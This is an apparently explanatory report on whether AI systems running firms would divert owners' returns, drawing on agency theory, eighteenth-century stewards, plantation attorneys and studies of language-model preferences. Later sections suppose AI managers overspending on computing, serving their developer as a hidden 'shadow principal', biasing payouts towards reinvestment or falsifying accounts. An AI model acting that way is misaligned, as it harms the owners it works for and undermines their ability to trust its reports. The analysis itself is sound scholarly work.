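# Would AI managers with no personal wants still divert their owners' returns?

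## What does it mean for a manager to capture owners' returns?

When one person owns a business and another runs it, the owner's income depends on the manager's decisions. Economists call this the agency problem. Adam Smith complained in 1776 that company directors, like the stewards of a rich man, watched over other people's money less anxiously than they would have watched their own. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), the paper from which most later work on the subject descends, opens with his complaint. Stewards and directors have households to support, and some of the money that never reached the owners went to those households. An AI manager, meaning an AI system that makes a firm's operating and investment decisions on behalf of human owners, has no household, so it lacks one motive for taking money. The owners may still not receive everything the firm earns for them,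 because money can fail to reach them without anyone taking it.

### The right to what is left

A company promises fixed payments to most of the people it deals with, such as wages to employees, interest to lenders and rent to a landlord. It promises no fixed amount to its owners, the shareholders. They hold what Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, call the residual claim, which is the right to whatever cash is left after the firm has made the payments it promised to others. In return for these payments, the others agree that the firm may use what they supply in the shareholders' interest.

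Ignoring tax, a firm with sales of £60 million and bills of £50 million makes a profit of £10 million. If sales fall by 5% to £57 million and the bills stay the same, profit falls by 30% to £7 million, and the owners bear the whole loss. They stand to gain as much if sales rise by 5% instead.

The people who carry that risk mostly don't have the final say over the money. A lender can sue over unpaid interest, but a shareholder who receives no dividend usually can't, because a company owes its shareholders no particular sum on any particular date until it declares a dividend. Under *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008*, the default rulebook for private companies in Britain, shareholders vote on the dividend only after the directors have recommended an amount, which they can reduce but not increase. Shareholders also have a "reserve power" to give the board orders. Using it takes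 75% of the votes, according to Queen Mary University of London's guide to the rules, and the board must obey only if the order is consistent with its duties to the company.

An owner who wants cash can sell the shares instead. But the buyer then stands in the same position, and will pay only for the payouts that the buyer, or some later buyer, expects to receive. (A payout is cash that a firm hands to its owners, either as dividends or by buying back their shares.)

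In *A Survey of Corporate Governance*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) ask why investors ever get anything back, since they have little to contribute once they have handed over their money. A contract that specified what to do in every circumstance would protect them, but nobody can write one, so somebody must have the right to decide whatever the contract failed to foresee. Investors could keep that right, but they hired a manager because they did not know enough to make the decisions themselves, so most of the discretion ends up with the manager. American courts stay out of ordinary business judgments, and a shareholder with a small stake gains too little from studying the firm to justify the effort. In rich countries investors do mostly get paid, which Shleifer and Vishny attribute to legal protection and to large shareholders who have both the votes and the incentive to insist on it.

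The argument about discretion does not depend on the manager being human. If an owner appoints an AI system because it judges investments better than the owner can, the owner is, if anything, less able to tell which of its refusals to pay out returns are sound.

### One year's profit

Suppose the firm's trading has produced £10 million this year and the manager now decides where the money goes. Suppose also that the cost of capital, the return the owners could earn elsewhere at the same risk, is 8%. A new project must then return at least 8% to be worth their money. These figures are invented.

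| Use of the money | Amount | Effect on the owners | Who else benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payout | £4.0m | They have the cash | Nobody |
| Sound investment, earning 12% a year | £2.0m | Gain of £1.0m | Perhaps customers and staff |
| Poor investment, earning 4% a year | £2.0m | Loss of £1.0m | Perhaps nobody; perhaps a manager who likes running a bigger firm |
| Idle cash, earning 1% a year | £1.0m | Loss of about £30,000 for each year it sits there | The bank, a little |
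| Perquisites | £0.5m | Loss of up to £0.5m | The manager |
| Theft | £0.5m | Loss of £0.5m | The thief |

This calculation assumes that each investment earns its return forever. The sound one brings in £240,000 a year, and owners who can get 8% elsewhere would have to invest £3 million to match that income. It cost £2 million, so they are £1 million better off, although they have received nothing yet. The poor one brings in £80,000 a year, which they could have bought elsewhere for £1 million, so half of the money put into it is lost. It still raises the firm's annual profit, so a manager could truthfully report that profits had grown.

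Cash in a bank is safer than a factory, so its return should be compared with that of a safe deposit rather than with the 8%. If the owners could get 4% on such a deposit while the firm's account pays 1%, they lose £30,000 in the first year on the firm's £1 million. Over ten years, that money would grow to about £1.10 million in the firm's account, compared with £1.48 million in the owners' hands. A firm needs some cash in reserve to meet its wage bill in a bad month, so only the excess counts as a loss.

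Perquisites are benefits that a manager enjoys at the firm's expense. Shleifer and Vishny give the examples of plush carpets and company aeroplanes, and think these are probably the least costly of the abuses common in countries where courts limit theft by managers. They consider it costlier when managers expand the firm beyond what is rational, reinvest spare cash or pursue pet projects. Managers can also steal indirectly, by setting up a private company and selling it the firm's output below the market price. Shleifer and Vishny describe this practice as evidently common in the Russian oil industry of the 1990s.

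If the firm could soundly invest only £2 million, the owners would have done best with that project and a payout of £8 million. They got £4 million. The accounts would make this shortfall hard to see. An accountant would book the perquisites as a cost, and the thief would try to disguise the stolen money as one too, so the published profit would be £9 million. The payout ratio, the share of the year's profit that the firm pays out, would then be 44%, slightly better than the true 40%. The remaining £5 million would appear as retained earnings, meaning profit that the firm has kept. That figure combines the sound project, the poor one and the idle cash, and in the first year an outsider would have little way to tell them apart.

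### Losses that nobody gains

In the invented year, the poor investment cost the owners as much as the perquisites and the theft together, and possibly made no one richer. The standard definition of agency cost covers such losses. Jensen and Meckling add up what the owners spend on watching and restraining the manager, what the manager spends on guarantees of good conduct, and a "residual loss", which is the money value of the harm that remains because the manager's decisions still differ from those that would serve the owners best. The residual loss counts only harm to the owners. The agency rent is whatever part of the total the manager gains, and it may be much smaller than the agency cost.

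Shleifer and Vishny describe a project that gives the manager $10 of personal benefit and costs the investors $20. The manager's $10 is the rent, and the other $10 of the investors' loss goes to nobody. If the project went ahead without any benefit to the manager, the investors would still lose $20. Jensen and Meckling expect trouble because manager and owner each pursue their own ends, so it is much harder to say whether the project would go ahead without that benefit. The losses can therefore be counted the same way under an AI manager, but Jensen and Meckling's explanation of what causes them may not apply.

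In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) argues that much of the agency problem carries over to AI agents: the agent knows things that its user does not, it has discretion, and its loyalty is in doubt. Kolt is less confident that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that make decisions people cannot interpret, at a speed and scale no human agent could match. In one example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months. Kolt asks which methods the agent may use, and whether it must report back or seek consent along the way. The instruction also leaves open when the user gets the money, so an agent that reached $1 million and spent it all on more inventory would arguably have done what the user asked.

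In this report, capture means any lasting diversion of returns from owners, whether or not anyone else enjoys them. A narrower definition that required someone to end up with the money would settle the case of AI managers by wording alone, because a manager that cannot enjoy anything could never capture anything for itself, however little its owners received. The broad definition groups theft with well-meaning incompetence, but keeping agency rent as a separate term preserves most of the difference.

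Capture must be "lasting", so a reserve that the firm later pays out with fair interest does not count. A project that looked sound on the information available and then failed is not capture either, but habitually approving projects expected to return 4% is. An auditor's fee is an agency cost but not capture, because the owners chose to spend it.

### Taken, wasted, deferred, or out of reach

Owners can lose money through theft, perquisites, poor investment or idle cash, and their remedies differ considerably. In the theft and most of the perquisites, someone else has the money, and a court can in principle order its return. The £1 million wasted in the poor investment went on equipment that will never earn back its cost, and suing the manager will not make the equipment worth more. The idle £1 million is still inside the firm, so the owners lose only the difference in interest, provided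 the cash reaches them one day.

Owners can lose the power to demand payment even in a year when they receive every penny they are due. A manager might pay out the full £8 million and, in the same year, persuade shareholders to exchange their shares for new ones without votes. Each later payout would then depend on the manager's willingness to make it. Shleifer and Vishny suggest that the most important abuse may be entrenchment, in which managers make themselves hard to remove and stay on after they are no longer fit for the job. The power to demand payment also affects the value of a deferral. If owners can demand their deferred £1 million, it is like money in a bad savings account, but otherwise they are relying on the manager to pay it at some unspecified time.

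### Why the question arises now

Most people can manage without a dividend because they live on wages. In developed countries the owners of capital have historically received between 20% and 40% of national income. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argued that this share would rise towards 100% once machines could do all the work. That conclusion may be too strong. Forethought's later essay *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* considers the objection that some goods, such as concerts, consist partly in having a human perform. Still, any rise in capital's share would matter to people who depend on payouts. If a tenth of all capital income failed to reach its owners, the shortfall would be 3% of national income when capital's share is 30%, and 10% when it is 100%.

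Many people own no capital from which to draw an income. In 2022, by Trammell's figures, 42% of Americans held no stocks at all. Hence proposals such as "universal basic capital", under which governments would give everyone shares and people would live off the dividends. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, sort these schemes by how much control over the capital, as distinct from the income, each would give to citizens. A cash allowance from the state gives them very little. Shares with votes give more, and at the far end Trammell and Ho imagine machines fitted with a switch that lets each owner shut them down. (All this presumes that others go on respecting property claims, a premise to which Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, draws attention.)

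Companies have begun to put AI systems in charge of small businesses. Andon Labs gave a vending operation to an AI agent (Fortune, 2026). *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an AI system that runs three digital firms, where a human owner still approves the most important decisions.

The idea that an AI manager has no personal wants is an assumption, and only evidence can show how far it holds. Part of it is fairly safe, since software has no children to provide for and no retirement to fund. But an AI manager could still have other reasons to keep the money. It works towards whatever goal its instructions and training have given it, and some goals are easier to reach with more cash in hand. It may also have picked up human managers' habits from the human writing it was trained on. And the people who build, sell and operate it do have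 personal wants.

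## How did stewards and agents take from absent owners?

An eighteenth-century landowner who preferred to live in London had a steward, also called a land agent, run the estate. The steward let the farms, collected the rents, sold the timber, paid for repairs and sent the owner the rest. In *The duty of a steward to his Lord* (1727), the land surveyor Edward Laurence promised to expose the "Indirect Practices", meaning crooked ones, by which some stewards lessened their lords' estates. He first wrote the manual for the Duke of Buckingham's stewards and tenants. According to Webster's *Agents and Professionalisation* (2010), the published version was dedicated to landowners who had already suffered from their stewards' "knavery and unfaithfulness", and it warned owners against staying away for long.

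### Cheap leases and false accounts

A steward could take from an absent owner without falsifying the books. Suppose a farm would fetch £100 a year and the steward lets it to a friend for £80 on a 21-year lease. The friend pays £80 and the steward records £80, so an auditor who compares the rent book with the cash finds nothing wrong. The owner loses £20 a year for 21 years, and the friend can share the saving with the steward or return the favour another way. A stranger would bribe the steward for the same lease, perhaps with £50, or might pay him a few pounds a year to overlook some felled trees. The owner could catch either arrangement only with independent advice on what the land was worth, which Laurence gave for a living.

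An agent who advised on the value of land could also buy it for less than it was worth, perhaps in a relative's name. Trustees had the same temptation. In *Fox v Mackreth* (1788), a trustee responsible for selling a young man's estate bought it himself and soon resold it at a large profit. The Court of Chancery made him hand over the profit.

False accounts were riskier because they left evidence. Stewards usually kept a charge and discharge account, which listed all the money due from the estate (the charge) and subtracted whatever the steward had spent or handed over (the discharge). He owed the owner the difference. A dishonest steward could shrink that difference by leaving out receipts or inventing expenses. This was probably easier with timber than with rent, since a farm's rent was the same every year while income from timber varied.

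*Elite Women and the Agricultural Landscape, 1700–1830* (McDonagh, 2018) gives several examples. Olivia Bernard Sparrow accused one of her agents of stealing £7,000 and falsifying the wood and manorial accounts to hide the theft. The sum was about seven years' rent from a small gentry estate such as Elizabeth Hood's in Somerset, which brought in just over £1,000 in 1806. Elizabeth Montagu dismissed her Northumberland agent in 1786 over irregularities in the accounts, and Anna Maria Agar dismissed her agent for the same reason in the early 1830s.

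Some owners checked their stewards' accounts closely. The Duchess of Beaufort, widowed in 1756 with a twelve-year-old son, took a leading part in running his Badminton estate, which had debts of nearly £150,000. From 1760 the steward had to set each manor's expenses against its own rents, so the duchess could see which manors made money. By 1766, after twenty years of mostly overspending, the estate was running at a modest profit, helped by sales of land, horses and deer. When the duchess later inherited a second estate, its steward sent her a weekly account with the receipts, and she queried individual items. Such checks work well for finding invented expenses but much less well for finding a farm let for £20 too little, because no receipt records the rent a better bargain would have brought in.

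Such cases can't show how common stealing was, because they include only the agents whose employers caught them, and a successful thief leaves the same tidy accounts as an honest man. Landowners had mixed success in finding loyal agents, according to *Estate Administration* (2020), a historical study that draws on Welsh examples, and many chose badly despite the advice books. Webster points to other research that portrays many agents as competent men who did much to improve farming.

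### The plantation attorneys

Many owners of Caribbean sugar plantations lived much further away, in Britain, and a letter to the islands took weeks. They left their property to an attorney, typically a fellow planter with the legal power to act for the owner. The attorney made the commercial decisions and usually hired the manager, who ran the plantation from day to day. Enslaved people produced the income under force, so neither the owner nor the attorney had any decent claim to it. Enough of the owners' and attorneys' records survive for historians to study how well the owners did when the income was divided.

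Contemporaries thought absent owners fared badly under their managers. *The Mountravers Plantation Community*, a study of a plantation on Nevis, quotes the traveller Janet Schaw, who wrote that managers "live like princes at the expense of their thoughtless masters". John Luffman, writing from Antigua in the 1780s, accused them of taking plantation land to grow vegetables and having plantation workers tend the crop. The study describes these portraits as one-dimensional but acknowledges that corrupt and brutal managers existed. An ambitious manager had reason to save, because he could hope to buy a plantation of his own. Thomas Mills went out in the 1720s to work on his uncle's estates in St Kitts, later rented a plantation, and bought his own in 1758.

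Attorneys generally received a commission on the sugar they shipped, and some also received an annual fee. In 1828 the attorney on Lady Stapleton's estate earned a salary of £200 in Nevis currency, while the manager earned £330. John Pretor Pinney, who owned Mountravers, expected his friends to act as attorneys for nothing and was annoyed when one of them raised the subject of money. Some owners employed one man as attorney for one plantation and manager of another, which let him make consistent decisions for both but made him less accountable.

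A commission on shipments is easy to check, since whoever receives the sugar in Britain can count the barrels. But the commission doesn't depend on what the sugar cost to produce. If an invented plantation ships £8,000 of sugar a year, costs £5,000 to run and pays its attorney 5% of the value shipped, the attorney gets £400 and the owner £2,600. If the attorney then spends another £1,500 on supplies and hired labour, and the value of the crop rises by £1,000, his commission goes up by £50 and the owner's income falls by £550. If he were paid a share of the net income instead, the same decision would lower his pay.

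So commission on the crop did reward output over the owner's net income, at least on paper. The two conflicted only once an extra pound of spending brought in less than a pound's worth of sugar. Up to that point, the owner and the attorney both wanted a bigger crop, and the commission, unlike a flat fee, gave the attorney a reason to produce one. It also paid him for driving enslaved people harder that year, whatever that did to them and to later crops.

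### Higman, and a statistical test

For much of the twentieth century, historians sided with the complainants. Eric Williams, in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), described absentee ownership as the curse of the Caribbean. Barry Higman rejected much of this view in *Plantation Jamaica* (2005). He studied two attorneys, Simon Taylor at Golden Grove in the decade before the American Revolution and Isaac Jackson at Montpelier. He concluded that professional reputation and well-designed contracts kept attorneys' interests mostly aligned with owners'. Reputation mattered because an attorney known for cheating would struggle to find another client.

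Such contracts also existed on other islands. In the 1790s the Lascelles family, who owned estates in Barbados, offered their agents three-year terms with bonuses that rose with performance. The agents also had to enter into a bond, a promise to forfeit money in case of misconduct. Over the same period plantation records became more detailed, with lists of the enslaved population, crop accounts, statements of expenses and daily work logs. Higman wrote that the attorneys "squeezed the maximum possible product from the system and the people it oppressed".

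Higman compared attorneys with resident owners by looking at which Jamaican properties were still producing in 1847, after slavery ended. Properties that attorneys had run in 1832 were less likely to have failed. But most of the failed properties with resident owners were small and on marginal land, while attorneys had the best sites, so the difference may have had little to do with who was in charge.

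Smith and Forster (2018), in *‘The Curse of the Caribbean’?*, found better records on St Vincent and the Grenadines. The law there required someone from each estate to register its enslaved people and say whether he was acting as owner, attorney or in some other capacity. Planters also declared their crops for a local tax. Smith and Forster matched the two sets of records to get 1,454 yearly observations on 108 sugar estates between 1814 and 1829. Agents ran 49 of the estates throughout, owners ran 13, and the other 46 switched between agents and owners at least once.

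Estates run by agents produced an average of 193 hogsheads of sugar a year (a hogshead was a barrel of about 1,500 pounds), while those run by their owners produced 144. Agents may have been better at the job, or owners may have tended to hire them for the better land. Smith and Forster therefore made two comparisons. The first compares different estates, adjusting only for the year and the parish or island. The second, a fixed-effects model, compares each estate's output under an agent with its output under its owner, which removes the influence of soil, altitude and anything else about the estate that did not change.

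| | Sugar a year | Revenue a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average estate | 178 hogsheads | £8,378 |
| Agents' effect, comparing different estates | +45 hogsheads | +£2,400 |
| Agents' effect, comparing each estate with itself | −4 hogsheads | +£29 |

The agents' advantage came almost entirely from the land. Once Smith and Forster allowed for that, they could not distinguish the agents' results from the owners'. But the 95% margin of error is about 12 hogsheads and £800 either way, so agents could have cost the average estate 9% of its revenue without the test detecting it.

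Owners chose when to hand over to agents, so the comparison would also mislead if they tended to do so after a run of good harvests or when they expected bad ones. Smith and Forster therefore looked for handovers that nobody had chosen, and found eight estates where the owner died without a successor to take over. Output dipped on some of them around the time of the death, but it did not generally decline under the agents who followed. A statistical estimate based on these deaths put output about 8 hogsheads higher under agents, again too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Smith and Forster acknowledge that eight estates are very few.

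An earlier version of the study, Smith and Forster (2013), estimated the most each estate could have produced with its land and workforce, and how far it fell short. Some of those models suggested that agents were the more efficient managers. In the 2018 results, agents did neither better nor worse.

This is good evidence against the charge that agents let plantations go to ruin, at least on these islands in these years, but much weaker evidence that the owners received their money. Smith and Forster wanted to test profit as well but had no data on costs, so an attorney who billed the estate for supplies that never arrived would have passed their test. So would the attorney of the invented plantation, who raised revenue by an eighth while the owner's income fell by a fifth. Comparing agents with resident owners also sets a modest standard, since some resident owners were poor managers themselves.

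A few absent owners of estates in St Vincent did check on them. Hugh Perry Keane, who complained of "the villainous mismanagement of my Estate", twice sailed out to correct it. James Adam Gordon sent a special attorney to inspect his Fairhall estate in 1824, and the reports sharply criticised its management.

### Isabel Collings's £100

Some managers openly kept money from an owner. When Mark Kirkby of Sledmere, in Yorkshire, died in 1748 without a will, his widowed sister Isabel Collings inherited a share of his estate. McDonagh puts her average income from it at just over £1,200 a year between 1751 and 1759. Her nephew Richard Sykes, who had inherited the main house, managed the property for her. He collected the rents, organised the repairs and invested the profits in bonds and mortgages, including loans to himself and his brother. Collings signed the accounts every year. She took little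 more than an occasional £100 in cash, and eventually left most of the estate and the investments to the two brothers.

If she had drawn £100 every year, her payout ratio would have been about 8%, and close to £10,000 would have stayed under her nephew's management over the nine years, before any interest. Sykes could borrow the money she did not draw at once, and he or his brother might later inherit it. As her manager, he also decided on her behalf what interest to charge on his own loan, what security to ask for and what to do if he paid late.

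This doesn't prove that Sykes cheated his aunt. McDonagh records no complaint from her, and she may have needed little cash and been glad to help her nephews. If so, the arrangement was closer to a gift than to capture. But the accounts would look much the same if she had wanted the money and had not liked to ask. They could also have been entirely accurate. A mortgage that pays interest is a respectable investment, and her wealth grew on paper while very little of it reached her.

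### What an agent without wants could still do

Bribes, private vegetable plots, loans to oneself and cheap purchases of the owner's land all depend on a manager having personal wants. A manager with no household to support or plantation to save for has no use for the proceeds, or for the £7,000 that Sparrow accused her agent of stealing. False accounts are a less certain case, because a manager can also falsify them to hide a failure, which requires only some reason to appear successful.

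The other losses require only that the manager has discretion and that the owner cannot tell a good decision from a bad one. A steward who misjudges the market can sign the same lease as one who has taken a bribe, and the owner loses £20 a year either way. The attorney in the invented example overspent to earn his commission, but a manager with no interest in money might spend just as much if instructed to ship as much sugar as possible. Sykes had private reasons to keep his aunt's money invested. A manager who believed in reinvestment could have left her with the same £100, as long as she kept signing the accounts.

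## Does removing personal wants remove the motive?

In its simplest form, economic theory implies that a manager with no personal wants would take nothing. Jensen and Meckling model a founder who runs a firm and sells some of its shares to outsiders. While the founder owns the whole firm, a pound spent on a finer office costs them a pound. Once they own only a share *a*, it costs them *a* pounds and the outsiders bear the rest. The founder therefore keeps spending until the last pound brings them a benefit worth *a* pounds. A founder with 95% of the shares will spend a pound of the firm's money on something worth as little as 95p to them personally, and a founder with 10% will do so for something worth as little as 10p.

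Jensen and Meckling count spending as a perquisite only to the extent that it costs the firm more than the firm gains from it. A better chair that pays for itself in better work is therefore not a perquisite.

Suppose the firm would be worth £10 million if it spent nothing on perquisites. The first pound of perquisites is worth £2 to the founder, and each further pound is worth slightly less, falling to £1 when spending reaches £100,000 and to nothing at £200,000. These figures are invented, and all future spending is counted at its value today. If *F* is the amount already spent, the next pound is worth 2 − *F*/100,000. The founder stops when this equals *a*, so total spending is £100,000 × (2 − *a*).

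| Founder's share | Spent on perquisites | Value of the firm | Fall in value since full ownership | Worth of the extra perquisites to the founder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | £100,000 | £9,900,000 | None | None |
| 95% | £105,000 | £9,895,000 | £5,000 | £4,875 |
| 50% | £150,000 | £9,850,000 | £50,000 | £37,500 |
| 10% | £190,000 | £9,810,000 | £90,000 | £49,500 |

The agency cost is the fall in value beyond the first £100,000, because a sole owner who spends that much on a fine office is spending their own money. At 50% ownership the agency cost is £50,000, of which £37,500 is a benefit to the founder and the rest is lost.

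Outsiders who foresee the extra spending will pay £4,925,000 for half the firm instead of £4,950,000, which leaves the founder with total wealth of £9,850,000. The founder bears the whole £50,000, and so has a reason to accept audits and spending limits that would reassure the buyers.

### With the taste set to zero

Now suppose the manager gets no benefit from perquisites. The first pound spent on them is worth nothing to the manager but still costs the manager *a*. The manager therefore spends nothing on them, whether they hold 50%, 10% or 1% of the shares. The firm is worth £10 million in every case, and the agency cost disappears. Jensen and Meckling list managers' tastes among the factors that determine the size of agency costs.

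They also doubted that perquisites were the main problem. They thought owners probably lost more because a manager with a small stake has less reason to look for profitable new ventures, which takes effort and may mean learning an unfamiliar technology. An AI manager might escape that problem too. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that most people dislike work, but an AI agent need not. Its designers choose the reward function, the score that training teaches the system to raise, and could in principle choose one that rules out shirking, so owners would not need to watch for it. A manager that enjoys nothing and minds no amount of work has no reason to take perquisites or shirk, which is the strongest case for expecting owners to receive their money in full.

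But an AI manager normally owns no shares, so *a*, the manager's share of the equity, is zero. If it also has no taste for perquisites, it has no reason within the model either to spend the owners' money or to refrain, and the model doesn't determine what it will do. Jensen and Meckling's founder holds back out of a desire for wealth, which is also a personal want. An AI manager's restraint has to come from its instructions and training, and the weight these give to the owners' returns takes the place of *a*. A human manager with a 5% stake will ignore any use of the firm's money that is worth less than 5p in the pound to them. If an AI manager gives the owners' returns almost no weight, even a very faint preference for something else could decide where the money goes.

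Managers can divert owners' returns to things other than their own consumption. Jensen and Meckling include anything that satisfies the manager at the firm's expense, such as charitable gifts and the affection of employees. A preference for running a larger firm would fit their model equally well, and a manager with no household wants could still have it.

A manager that gives full weight to the owners' returns must still work out what the owners would like. Hadfield and Koh compare specifying a reward to writing a contract. Neither can cover every circumstance, so designers can't be sure what the finished system is optimising. An owner might say she wants a decent income but doesn't want to starve the business. Software that acts on such remarks increasingly uses a language model (an AI system that produces text, on which most AI agents now run) to turn them into numbers. Ford, Bahk and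 colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six language models for numerical judgments of this kind about flights, apartments and hotels. The answers contradicted one another so much that no single set of values could reproduce them.

Ford and colleagues did not test dividends, and inconsistent judgments about dividends would lead the manager to pay out too much in some years and too little in others. That would be a nuisance but hardly capture, which requires errors in one direction. A person who owns shares in fifty firms with fifty human managers can hope that many of the managers' misjudgments cancel out. If the same AI model manages all fifty firms, a bias towards reinvestment will probably appear in every one.

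### What language models choose

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have preferences of their own. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. Some outcomes concerned the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty. Others offered the model something, such as a kayak, $500,000 or ten terabytes of cloud storage. In most of the experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options to cancel out any habit of picking the first.

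They then gave each outcome an average score, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for wavering. On their model, the probability of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ²*x* + σ²*y*)),

where Φ converts the gap between the scores into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages are equal, the probability is 50%. If they are one point apart and each outcome has a variance of 0.5, it is 84%.

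The scores predicted the choices of larger language models better than those of smaller ones. No set of scores would predict the choices of a system that answered haphazardly. The largest models also had circular preferences, preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, less than 1% of the time. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their own top-scoring option more than 60% of the time. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, which looks more like a personal want than any of the other results.

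Some of this may be an artefact of the questions. Someone who has to answer "A" or "B" will pick one even if they care about neither. Some models, when they had no clear preference, always chose "A" or always chose "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and the scores fit better once they averaged over both orders of the options. They also found that the rankings barely changed when they translated the questions, reworded them or placed them within pages of programming work.

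Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five language models make the same kinds of choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task at all. Across more than 1.2 million choices, changing the task affected the models' preferences far more than paraphrasing did. Preferences between countries differed significantly in 37% of comparisons between tasks. In a separate test with 50 outcomes, the models ranked the outcomes in broadly the same order across tasks, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. With a change of that size, a model that would give up two lives in one region to save one elsewhere while writing an essay would give up about five while writing a news article.

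So the preferences follow some pattern but can change. An owner who gives an AI manager a questionnaire before appointing it may therefore learn little about how it will weigh dividends against growth when it drafts a budget. Hadfield and Koh also resist treating AI agents as textbook economic actors, and cite Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, who question whether language models' preferences are stable at all.

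### Choosing is not the same as wanting

Mazeika and colleagues measure a preference as a tendency to pick one description over another. A manager can have such preferences without wanting to consume anything, just as a wine merchant can rank every bottle in the shop without wishing to drink any of them. A manager who does want to consume something will also go to some trouble, or give something up, to have it. The founder in Jensen and Meckling's model, for example, gives up *a* pounds of personal wealth for each pound of perquisites.

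Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models put more effort into work that furthers outcomes they prefer. They first ranked the preferences of seven models, and the rankings predicted 94% of the choices held back for checking. They then had the models write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese. They told each model that a sponsor would fund an outcome if its work won a competition. In one version the outcome was near the top of the model's ranking, and in the other it was near the bottom. Three other language models judged the work without knowing which version it came from.

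The judges favoured the work done for the preferred prize 51.2% of the time, too close to 50% to distinguish from chance, so there was no clear sign that the prize made the models work better. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than no prize at all. The models could do better, since the judges preferred their work 77% of the time when the instructions stressed how much good performance mattered. Work done for a harmful cause was worse than work done for no cause. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the rankings do not reveal desires of the kind that motivate animals and people.

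This is good evidence against the simple view that an AI system secretly strives for whatever it ranks highly. But the prizes were lives saved and government policies, not anything for the model's own use. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most advanced models because of the cost.

A manager's job also differs from an essayist's because much of it is choosing. Suppose an AI manager must either pay out £1 million or spend it on a warehouse, and the case is close. A preference for larger firms can decide it without any extra effort from the manager. Zhou and Ackerman mention a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences did predict their advice on charitable donations and which requests they refused, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Recommending a dividend seems closer to advising on a donation than to performing a task such as translating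 Chinese.

A language model may also seem more considerate in its answers than in its conduct. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave more weight to a partner's payoff when answering standard questions about preferences than when playing strategic games. An AI manager might likewise put its owners first in an interview but give them less weight in its decisions.

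Language models can reproduce the spending habits of people who enjoy things. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested models on choices between ordinary and premium purchases. When the prompt gave a pleasurable reason for buying, the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium option as when the reason was practical. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect. People respond to such cues similarly, and the models presumably learned the pattern from human writing. An AI manager with the same habit could buy an expensive office sofa because the request called it a treat, and the owners would pay for a perk that the manager could not enjoy.

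### Computing power as pay

Jensen and Meckling's (1976) list of perquisites includes "a larger than optimal computer to play with", which may be the most important item for an AI manager. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) consider the objection that economists' models do not apply to AI systems because nobody pays them a wage. They reply that some other resource the system cares about could replace the wage, and suggest computing power, which an AI system needs to run. The agency rent would then be any extra computing power the system obtained and could use for its own purposes.

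This requires the AI manager to have purposes of its own, beyond the job, and the experiments on preferences give only weak support for that. An AI manager might also seek computing power as a means to its assigned goal, which would not require such purposes. Existing theory also doesn't establish how large the rent would be. Carlier and Davidson cite a finding that rents rise as the agent's task becomes more complex and harder to monitor, but most economic models assume that the owner understands the situation at least as well as the agent. They searched extensively and found only two papers in which the owner was the less capable reasoner.

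An AI manager can also overuse computing power without wanting any. Suppose it makes 50,000 purchasing decisions a year and can spend more on computing to think each one through. The first £10 of computing spent on a decision improves it by £100 on average, the second by £15, the third by £6 and the fourth by £2.

The owners would like the manager to stop after spending £20, since the third £10 brings in only £6. A manager trained to make the best possible purchase, without counting its own running costs, will spend all £40. The last £20 improves each decision by £8, so the owners lose £12 per decision, or £600,000 a year. The manager overspends as the founder would with a share of zero, because it bears none of the cost and so keeps spending as long as the decision improves at all.

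Designers could address this by including the computing bill in the manager's target, but that works only if someone can estimate how much an extra £10 of thinking is worth, and the manager is probably better placed to do that than anyone else. An owner can see how much the firm paid for computing, but not how many bad purchases it avoided as a result. Trials in which AI agents run businesses at least make it possible to compare such bills with real sales.

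The wasted £600,000 is not entirely a loss to society, because whoever sold the firm the extra £1 million of computing made a profit on the sale.

### Shadow principals

Jensen and Meckling's list of perquisites also includes buying supplies from friends. An AI manager has no friends in the ordinary sense, but it has a developer with shareholders and staff to pay. A seller of computing power would gain if the manager thought for too long, and that seller may be the developer.

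In economics, a principal is the person for whom an agent acts. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use "shadow principals" for parties whose interests an AI agent serves while it appears to work only for its user. A shadow principal might be the company that supplies the AI model, or an advertiser. Stocker and Lehr worry that such parties could shape an agent's aims in ways users can't detect, so that users wrongly believe they have exclusive control. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often this happens.

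Suppose the developer of an AI manager also sells web hosting. The firm needs hosting, and a rival offers it for £1 million a year. The manager signs with its own developer for £1.1 million and gets the same service. If the hosting costs either supplier £900,000 a year to provide, the developer makes £200,000 a year from the contract, while the owners lose £100,000 and the rival misses out on £100,000 of profit. The developer gains twice what the owners lose, so it may have a strong motive to win the contract even when the harm to any one firm is small.

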